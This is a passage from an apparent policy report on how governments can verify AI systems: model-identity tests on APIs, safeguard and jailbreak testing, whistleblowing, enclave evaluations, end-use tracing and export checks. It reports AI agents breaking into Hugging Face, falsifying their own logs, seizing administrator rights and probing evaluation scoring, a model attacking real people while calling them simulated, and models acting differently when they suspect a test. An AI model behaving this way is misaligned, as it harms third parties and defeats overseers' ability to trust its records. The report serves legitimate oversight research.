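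It would also make sense to require developers, even before the rest of the system is ready, to save and hash copies of their models during training. Inspectors can install taps and sensors later, but nobody can check a training run by recomputing segments of it once the developer has deleted the intermediate copies.

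## Checking how models are deployed

Once a model is on sale, an agency can test it without entering the data centre by buying ordinary access and seeing what a customer would get, as NGOs already do with consumer products. This is a black-box test, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs. It can often show whether a company is serving the model it claims and whether its safeguards work, but only for the version on public sale.

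Most developers sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts to a model and receive answers. Other companies host models they didn't develop. Either way, the customer connects to an endpoint, one provider's service for one model. The customer picks the model by name, but nothing in the reply proves which model produced it.

### Comparing answers with a reference

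A provider can save money by quantizing the advertised model (storing its parameters less precisely) or replacing it with a smaller one. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because the provider can instruct it to give any name. A single answer to an ordinary prompt is also weak evidence, because models generate text partly at random.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, got round the randomness by comparing whole sets of answers. The tester sends a fixed list of prompts to the endpoint several times, and sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model. A two-sample test then estimates whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. It scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character, and combines the scores:

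Distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the endpoint's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the endpoint runs the genuine model, answers from the two sets resemble each other as much as answers within each set do, and the distance between the sets is close to zero. To see how large a distance chance alone could produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester reports a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

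The test can also miss a real change. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, its median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It therefore missed a typical alteration almost one time in four. It detected all complete substitutions except some swaps between members of Meta's Llama family, which it caught about three times in four.

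Gao and colleagues then checked 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar. At the 1% false-alarm rate they chose, 31 endpoints serving the genuine model would produce 0.3 false alarms on average, so chance cannot explain 11. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the genuine model as a different company's model would be. The test does not reveal the cause, which could be quantization, a badly set option or something else. Only two of the providers had disclosed any change that would affect the answers. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The code is public, so an agency could repeat the audit for a few dollars.

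### Providers that cheat only some of the time

A provider trying to avoid detection might send only one request in ten to a cheaper model, or recognise a tester who keeps sending the same 25 prompts and give that account the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, which makes the tester harder to spot. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester typically generates another 100 answers to each prompt on a trusted copy of the model and ranks the endpoint's answer among them. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from top to bottom.

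Honest providers do not all run a model in the same way. They choose how random its answers are, penalise repetition and add hidden instructions, usually without telling anyone. A test that treats one setup as the only correct one will wrongly flag honest providers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a method meant to distinguish unusual settings from a substitute model. An unusual setting shifts all the answers a little, whereas a substitute model adds a few answers that would be very unlikely from the claimed model. The tester first corrects for the overall shift and then counts the remaining outliers.

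TokenRhythm tested this on 26 honest endpoints and on mixtures with a known share of substituted answers. With 200 requests, about 20 of them answered by the wrong model, the method detected the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of request. It raised false alarms in no more than 6.9% of audits of any honest endpoint. The 2024 and 2025 tests, adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, never detected a 10% substitution in short answers. This comparison comes from a rival method's paper, but the weakness is plausible because both tests look for a change in the answers as a whole.

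The new method misses some substitutions too. In one realistic case, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The method never detected the substitute when it handled 10% of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it handled 25%. Testing with more requests improves detection in most cases. For example, doubling them to 400 raised the lowest of the main detection rates from 33% to 62%.

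### Closed models

Most of these tests need a trusted copy of the model, which an agency can download only if the developer has published the weights. With a closed model, the agency has to use the service's own answers as its reference.

| What the agency wants to know | What it can compare the answers with |
|---|---|
| Is a host running the genuine open-weight model? | A trusted copy of the published weights |
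| Is a reseller passing on the genuine closed model? | Answers from the developer's own service |
| Has the developer changed its closed model? | Earlier answers from the same service |
| Is the developer serving the version that passed its safety tests? | Answers that an evaluator saved while testing that version |

A reseller can be several steps removed from the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one, run by an individual, that drew on more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of them as having undisclosed origins. *KBF* (2026) presents a test that compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one, using the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. The test detected all 155 substitutions its designers tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. With so few comparisons, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate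 as high as 17%.

If the developer has changed the model, the agency can't use the official service as a reference and can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. Some APIs return each word's probability along with the answer, which makes small changes easy to see. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used these probabilities to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When asked about the changes, two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

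Where an API returns only text, a tester can detect changes to the model with the technique in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). It looks for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to give different replies, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which reply it gives. The paper reports tests on 131 endpoints, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier black-box methods. An agency could afford to run the technique continuously, but it should repeat the test after any positive result before contacting the company, because a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

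By comparing a deployed system over time, an agency can estimate when it changed and request that week's records. The comparison doesn't show whether the developer replaced the model, adjusted a filter or rewrote the hidden instructions, or whether the system became less safe. A change can be serious even if the model itself stays the same. xAI's chatbot Grok ran on altered instructions three times in 2025 because of rogue employees or faulty updates.

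Developers' documents rarely help outsiders link a safety test to the model on sale. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served was the one in its safety documents. A model's name can also stay the same when the model changes. DeepSeek has offered several versions under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or some competitive uses in their terms of service, which may discourage outside testing, so Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for tests in the public interest.

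Government evaluators could narrow this gap fairly cheaply. When they test a model before its release, they could save its answers to a few hundred secret prompts, then buy access after the launch and send the same prompts again. Different answers would not prove that the developer had swapped the model, because it might have added a filter after the test. But the developer would have to explain a specific discrepancy, shown by evidence it does not control.

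### Testing the safeguards

A tester can check a claim such as "the filter for biological weapons is switched on" by sending requests that the filter should block. If the system refuses all 300 requests in a random sample, its failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 1%. But a determined attacker would word requests to get round the safeguards, so testers also have to look for wordings that do this, known as jailbreaks.

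The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time it took to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on most prohibited requests, rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. A regulator would therefore learn little from a claim that safeguards "work". Another team could check a more specific claim, such as that skilled testers failed to find a universal jailbreak in 20 hours, although the result will depend on that team's skill.

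A test from an ordinary account shows only how the model behaves for that kind of account. A company might relax its filters for a large business customer or a government department, and a tester with a personal subscription would not detect this. To check a claim about every paying customer, an agency could ask a random sample of customers to run the same prompts from their own accounts.

Government institutes have done much of their safeguard testing with the developer's help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave UK AISI and CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology) access to its systems at various stages of development. Such access allows much deeper tests than a subscription does, but it is voluntary, so the developer can refuse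 or withdraw it.

An evaluator doesn't need the developer's help when the weights are public, because it can run the model on its own machines and know exactly which model it is testing. NIST's list of CAISI's 2026 evaluations of Chinese models includes DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which both have open weights. Digital Watch reports that CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading US models. But the results of a safeguard test may not hold for other copies of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards.

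In July 2026 CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a week after the model's release and before its weights were due to be released. In their tests, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits or carry out cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a small company network. Because of the way Moonshot was hosting the model, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The assessment doesn't mention whether Moonshot helped.

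To measure the full abilities of the closed US models in the same comparison, CAISI and UK AISI tested them with their safeguards switched off. The assessment therefore provides evidence about Kimi K3's safeguards, but it doesn't show that they are weaker than those of the US models.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so a company could pass a safety test with a model that acts less safely in ordinary use.

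Anthropic has published an estimate of how often awareness of a test affects what its models do. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the forum user cheema (2026), the company reviewed transcripts of its own automated audit with tools that read a model's internal states. Awareness of a test appeared to influence a real choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed or by how much. Without that, readers cannot correct the results of the safety tests, even roughly.

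When a model suspects it is being tested, good results are weakened more than bad ones, because the model may be behaving well in expectation of an examiner. Misconduct is hard to excuse on the ground that the model thought the setting was artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a UK AISI cyber evaluation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In reconstructions of the test, it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

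The identity tests are less vulnerable to this problem, because a model would have to change the statistical patterns in its output across hundreds of routine prompts to defeat them. The greater risk for these tests is that the company recognises the tester. To check safeguards and general behaviour, an agency would want to compare test results with records of real use, which the company holds.

### Use inside the company

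Developers often use new models in their own research long before they sell them, and some models never go on sale. Outsiders can't buy access to these models or monitor a public endpoint. Government institutes may know little more. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers are not told how companies train their leading models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Checking how these models are used therefore depends on people who work inside the company, as employees or visitors.

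An employee might know that an untested model had been given access to the company's code, or that a safety filter was off for a month. California's SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the Act. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

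SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors fall outside that group, and so may the engineers who run the servers and know best which model is on them. California's general whistleblower law gives other employees some protection if they report a suspected breach of law to a government agency. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader and includes contractors and former staff. A protected report can still be wrong, so an agency should use it to decide which records to demand, and should ask early for dates, system names and the names of other witnesses.

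Outside evaluators working inside an AI company, as Anthropic plans to allow, can watch how staff use an unreleased model and ask follow-up questions the same day. Their independence depends on who chooses the records they see and who approves what they publish.

Some evaluations can take place without either side showing the other its secrets. OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic tried this in 2024, in the confidential-computing pilot mentioned earlier. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that a researcher first wrote the test code using made-up stand-ins for the model and the questions. Both sides read and approved the code, then sent their real files, encrypted, to an enclave, which is a protected area of a chip. The enclave ran the test, returned the result to the authorised researcher and shut down.

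The "real" files in that trial were public. GPT-2, an old model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds for the transfer and computing. The trial thus mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a procedure, and it provided no evidence about how well the enclave would protect a valuable model from theft.

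A later trial used assets that the parties actually wanted to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the auditing group AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. CAISI has since signed a research agreement with OpenMined on similar methods, according to NIST.

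Keeping the test questions secret stops a developer from preparing its model for them, but the developer still chooses which model to put into the enclave. An agency could record a hash of the tested model and require the developer's servers to prove that they had loaded a model with the same hash. Chips with confidential computing can already produce such a proof, which would link the tested model to the product. Abraham and Bucknall could not find this link at any of the nine companies.

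### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so outsiders could not have bought access to it. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual filters against cyber misuse. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of the incident and the best available example of what embedded investigators can establish when the company holds almost all the evidence.

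Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could only ask OpenAI for data, and could not search its systems directly or query the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with METR, including one that OpenAI had added. The scope left out similar behaviour in training since May, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's safeguards and response.

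On the first visit, METR received about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR questioned how OpenAI had assembled the dataset and later reported that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. It also gave them the contents of an unauthorised message board where the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

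METR checked the two sets of records against each other by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From the matches, it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of that activity, because parts of many were missing. An agency could use the same technique on any pair of logs, but it works less well as a check on deception when one company supplied both, as it did here. The main record from another source was Hugging Face's report of when it cut the agents off, which was consistent with the transcripts.

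Even if OpenAI was honest, the logs could also be unreliable because some agents had tried to falsify their own records. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small and obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages from the message board, agents had also gained administrator rights over a system that held the board. METR thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the messages but could not exclude it. Investigators now have to consider whether the AI system, as well as the company, could have edited the logs. Developers should store agents' logs where the agents have no permission to write.

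From this evidence, METR concluded that about 1,200 agents communicated on the board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers. These conclusions are fairly secure because they rest on many separate transcripts and messages. METR did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour, which are questions a regulator would probably ask next.

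METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so METR used the credits to run AI agents that did most of the analysis. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that its analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events, and that it could not be sure they had never lied. Another company's model could have re-read a sample of the transcripts as a check, if OpenAI had allowed it.

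OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published account, but METR kept the right to state whether the removals mattered. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text. It acknowledges that, while drafting and editing, it also considered that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It stands by its findings and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms".

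OpenAI controlled the dates, the data and the right to redact, so most of the inquiry was a careful reading of developer records rather than verification in the strict sense. But the investigators' objections got them more than four times as many transcripts, which a regulator reading OpenAI's own report could not have achieved. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

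An outside request for records can reveal gaps in a developer's own search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic discovered only in August, while assembling files for METR, that the search had missed a set of transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, which occurred in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. An agency that asks a developer for "all relevant logs" will receive only what the developer's search finds. It would do better to ask first for a list of every place where the company stores logs, and then choose its own sample from each.

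## Tracing what AI systems are used for

A developer's logs can show what a model wrote, but often not what the customer did with it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) gives the example of searching for software flaws. A hired security tester and a criminal could send the same prompt and get the same answer, and only the circumstances would show who was misusing the system. To verify an end use, an agency therefore needs evidence about the customer as well as the model. The amount of evidence available depends on how the system reaches the user.

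| Route to the user | Who can see the use | Traces elsewhere | What a government can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The developer, unless its contract stops it keeping transcripts | Payments, and the customer's own records | A sample of logs, chosen by the agency |
| Customer's own cloud account | The customer; the cloud provider sees volumes and locations | Invoices, contracts and staff emails | Billing and service records |
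| Open weights | Whoever runs the model | Tenders, patents and published research | Procurement documents, and visits to known users |
| Device or classified network | The operator | Contracts, wreckage and former staff | The buyer before the sale, and little afterwards |

For many civilian uses, the customer's ordinary records are better evidence than anything the AI company holds. The hospital group in the earlier example says it does not use its model to rank patients for treatment. If it buys a hosted service, the developer's logs may contain prompts for a ranking, but if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, no outside company has logs. Either way, a ranking would affect who gets treated when, so an inspector could ask how the hospital orders its waiting list and interview the clerks who manage it.

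### Hosted services

A developer that hosts its own model can record every prompt and answer. Harack and colleagues suggest the developer could commit to these records cryptographically, much as it would with training records, before the verifier picks a random sample to examine.

Here too, random sampling is good at finding sustained misuse but likely to miss a single prohibited request. Harack and colleagues warn that even a small amount of use might help someone make a biological or cyber weapon, so a verifier looking for such misuse would have to examine a large share of all use.

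Distilling a competitor's model is an unusual end use because the model's developer is the injured party and has a strong reason to report it. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but the most direct evidence of distillation is usually in the logs of the developer whose model was distilled, and in this case those developers are American companies that compete with the accused.

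An investigator could compare the logs with other evidence. Banks and resellers may know who paid for the accounts. A tester could look for the American model's characteristic patterns in the Chinese model's answers, although a model can also acquire such patterns from AI-written text on the web. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. That makes it more plausible that Chinese companies use it, but does not support any particular estimate of the scale.

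### A customer's own cloud account

Many organisations run AI services in an account they rent from a cloud provider, next to their own data. The provider can see how much storage and computing the account uses, and in which country, but it usually promises not to read the contents. If another company developed the model, that company may see nothing. A dispute over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud, Azure, tested how much an investigator can learn under these conditions.

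In May 2025, Microsoft published the results of a review by its own staff and an outside firm (Microsoft, 2025). The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read internal documents and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service or used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

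Three months later, +972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. It reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to the documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

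+972 Magazine equates that volume to about 200 million hours of audio, but acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. The conversion implies audio stored at about 128 kilobits per second, roughly ten times what a mobile phone call needs, so the same volume could hold far more calls or a lot of other data. The most serious claim, that the military used the recordings to plan airstrikes, is based on three intelligence sources.

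Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. In September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that nobody had opened the ministry's files. The investigators had worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence for parts of the reporting, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, and Microsoft disabled the subscriptions concerned. Smith also acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the factual findings did not change afterwards.

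The two reviews drew on similar material but reached different results, probably because the second had a precise allegation to test. An agency would also learn more by asking for a customer's storage and AI use by country and month than by asking for "any evidence of misuse". But these records show only how much storage and AI the ministry used, not what it used them for. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out that neither Microsoft nor the law firm looked at what the data contained. Microsoft's findings therefore support the claims about storage, but not those about surveillance or airstrikes.

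The Decoder also cites a report in the newspaper Globes that Microsoft examined whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026. If local staff withhold this kind of information, a regulator that questions only the head office will get an honest but incomplete answer.

Microsoft's decision may not have ended the use either. The data appeared to have left the country after the story came out, and sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. An agency tracing the use would have had to ask the next provider the same questions.

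### Open weights

Nobody has a central record of how people use a downloadable model. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, and anyone can run one without telling Alibaba. An agency therefore has to start with the users. Public bodies are the easiest to study because they often advertise what they want to buy.

China's military publishes many of its requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of them from 2023 and 2024. Their research centre, CSET, cites evidence that the military is seeking US-designed chips and using language models trained on such chips. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* mentions requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, among others.

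The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, found dozens of documents from the previous six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, saw a dozen military tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, but could not verify all of the tenders that Jamestown had seen. Qwen has the largest family of models on Hugging Face, so its appearance in only one tender is a reason not to infer use from popularity.

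A tender is good evidence of what a buyer wanted on a certain date, because the buyer wrote it for suppliers, not foreign analysts. It does not prove that anyone delivered the system or that soldiers use it. Jamestown also reports that defence companies have won contracts, which is stronger evidence, but an investigator would still need something like an acceptance test, a maintenance contract or a user's account to show that the system is in use.

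Tenders also don't show that the developer was involved. A contractor can build a military tool on DeepSeek's published weights without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. Public tenders leave out secret purchases, so a count of tenders may include plenty of office software and miss the most sensitive weapons projects.

### Devices and classified networks

A model inside a drone can run without any connection to its developer, and the developer's staff may have no right to inspect a model on a classified network. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed which military uses the company's terms could prohibit. Even a developer that wins such a dispute gains only a contractual right. If the contract forbade autonomous targeting, for example, the company would need the customer's logs, or an employee with security clearance, to learn of a breach. Government auditors with clearance could check more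 if the law gave them access.

Verification is harder still between rival states. Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. They call the political challenges severe, because an inspection thorough enough to convince a rival would also reveal information about the weapon.

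They consider several kinds of proof, each of which has a weakness:

- **The AI cannot fire the weapon.** Inspectors could examine the wiring, but they would see other secrets too, and the owner could alter the hardware later or have a remote AI system send the command to fire.
- **The device is too weak to act alone.** Its owner could show that it lacks the memory, processing speed or electrical power for full autonomy. Such limits say nothing about how people use the abilities it does have.
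- **The device contains an approved model.** The owner could replace the model through a software update after the inspection. Hardware that prevented this is speculative, and would also block the routine updates that armies want.
- **The device was used lawfully.** It could log its actions and send out a hash of each log at the time, so that a neutral body could check the logs after the conflict. A device that operates for months might not have room to store them, and logs kept at a base might not match what the device did.

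Harack and colleagues chose weapons as the hardest case and noted that secrecy is less of a problem for civilian devices. A safety regulator can require the maker of a delivery robot to hand over a unit for testing, then buy another from a shop to check whether it contains the same software.

### What export inspectors check

Governments already try to verify what foreign buyers do with weapons and with dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. Before granting a licence, officials may check that the buyer exists, that the order is genuine and that the declared use makes sense. After shipment, they may visit the buyer to see whether the goods arrived, are secure and are being used as declared.

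The US State Department does this for commercial arms exports under a programme called Blue Lantern. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* summarises the results for the 2025 fiscal year. The department began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable, for these reasons:

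| Reason for an unfavourable result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The foreign party refused to cooperate | 55 |
| Officials had adverse information about the party or considered it unreliable | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm the order or the delivery | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that the party existed | 9 |
| The party had no secure storage | 5 |

The reasons add up to 118, while 27% of 350 is about 95, so some cases presumably had more than one reason. None of these reasons requires proof that the buyer misused anything. An unfavourable result mostly means that officials could not get the assurance they wanted, which is enough for them to refuse a licence or put the buyer on a watch list.

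The unfavourable share was more than one-third in 2024, but neither figure is an estimate of misuse across all arms exports. Officials choose cases partly by using a watch list of about 295,000 names, so they should find more problems than they would in a random sample.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security checks dual-use goods, including AI chips. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Only 54 took place before a licence decision, and the rest were visits or similar checks after shipment. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 560 for every pre-licence check. It judges the other applications mainly from paperwork. Avellar calls on-site inspections effective but too costly to be routine. Video tours are cheaper, but Avellar warns that an owner could stage or fake them.

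A check also achieves little if nobody acts on the result. The US Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) examined a separate system for arms that the government itself transfers to foreign partners. It found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents that might be violations. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and could not show that it had decided whether most of the known incidents met the legal test for reporting.

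Much of this procedure depends on the object staying in one place and doing one job. An inspector who finds a machine tool in the right factory learns something about its likely use for years to come, but finding 1,000 AI chips at the right address doesn't provide the same information, because the chips could forecast the weather one week and design a weapon the next. Customers who rent computing time receive no object to inspect, so the equivalent of a visit is a review of the service records.

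Vetting before the sale carries over better because it depends on the buyer, not the product. For cloud computing, it amounts to the customer identification described earlier. It is impossible for open weights, which involve no sale and no list of recipients.

Sellers of computing time and hosted models can suspend a customer's account the same day the customer refuses an inspection, whereas a government that has already shipped a missile can do little about a refusal except withhold further missiles. A regulator could therefore treat refusal to answer questions about a high-risk use as grounds for suspension, as long as the customer had a chance to explain. Microsoft gave the Israeli ministry such a chance before completing its investigation.

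### How closely to watch users

Checking what people use AI for requires someone to examine their activity. Harack and colleagues note that governing use is likely to require far more private or security-sensitive information than governing development. People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and legal trouble, and companies paste in unpublished plans. A government with access to chat logs could search them for dissidents as easily as for bomb-makers, and users who expected that might avoid the service or move to open-weight models that nobody monitors.

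One reply is that an agency seldom needs to watch everyone. It could check only a few high-risk uses, such as ranking patients, mass surveillance or controlling weapons, where most users are organisations it can name. It could then require only those organisations to keep records. The Microsoft case partly supports this reply, since the company withdrew services on the basis of business records alone. However, the investigators knew where to look only because insiders had already talked to reporters.

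Targeting works less well when the danger comes from an unknown individual. To find one user among millions who is asking for help with a pathogen, a developer has to run an automated filter over every conversation, even if staff read only those that the filter flags. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day and its filter wrongly flags one in 10,000, reviewers will receive 10,000 innocent conversations a day.

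A government can limit the intrusion by letting the developer run the filter and do the first review, and by demanding named users' conversations only with a court order. It would then depend on the developer to report what the filter finds. The government could check that the filter works, without reading users' messages, by sending prohibited requests from test accounts and counting how many the developer reports.

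## How far a government can rely on NGO reports

Microsoft cut off some of the Israeli ministry's services only after journalists published a specific allegation. NGOs make similar allegations about AI companies, often based on evidence anyone could collect. An agency that receives one has to decide how much of it to accept and how much to recheck.

### Gas turbines in Memphis

xAI announced its Colossus data centre in Memphis in June 2024 and soon began installing gas turbines to power it. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* is a timeline of the dispute by the non-profit lawyers (SELC) who opposed the turbines. In August 2024 SELC asked the county health department for the site's permits, and the department found none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines, with a combined capacity that the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy put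 at nearly 250 megawatts.

In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) flew over xAI's South Memphis facility with SouthWings, a group of volunteer pilots, and photographed 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, answered that xAI had told him only 15 were operating. Days later SELC returned with a thermal camera and found 33 of the 35 giving off significant heat, according to its *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* (2025). SELC is inconsistent about how 35 compares with the earlier figure. In one place it calls 35 "more than double" the disclosed number, which fits the 15 in the application, and in another "nearly double" the known number, which implies about 18.

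The figure of 35 turbines is reliable because anyone can count them in a photograph. The claim that 33 were running is an inference from heat at one moment, and a turbine stays hot for a while after it stops. SELC also took the thermal pictures after the mayor had spoken. But for the mayor's figure to have been right, xAI would probably have had to start about 18 more turbines within days, so it is more likely that the figure was wrong.

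Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that county officials maintained the turbines did not need a permit, so the argument moved from how many there were to what the law required. On 17 June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) sent a letter threatening to sue xAI on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. According to SELC's timeline, xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after that letter. The removal must have taken more than two weeks, because an SELC press release (2025) cites a satellite image from 1 July that shows at least 24 turbines still there, nine more than the 15 the health department permitted the next day.

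A local air pollution board dismissed SELC's appeal as moot in December. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even temporary turbines need permits, which supported SELC's legal argument. Neither decision addressed how many turbines had been running in April. That number also mattered to anyone estimating the site's computing from its power supply, because the draft permit omitted the other 20 turbines.

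### Sexualised images from Grok

Late in December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results:

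| | In the sample | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images of likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

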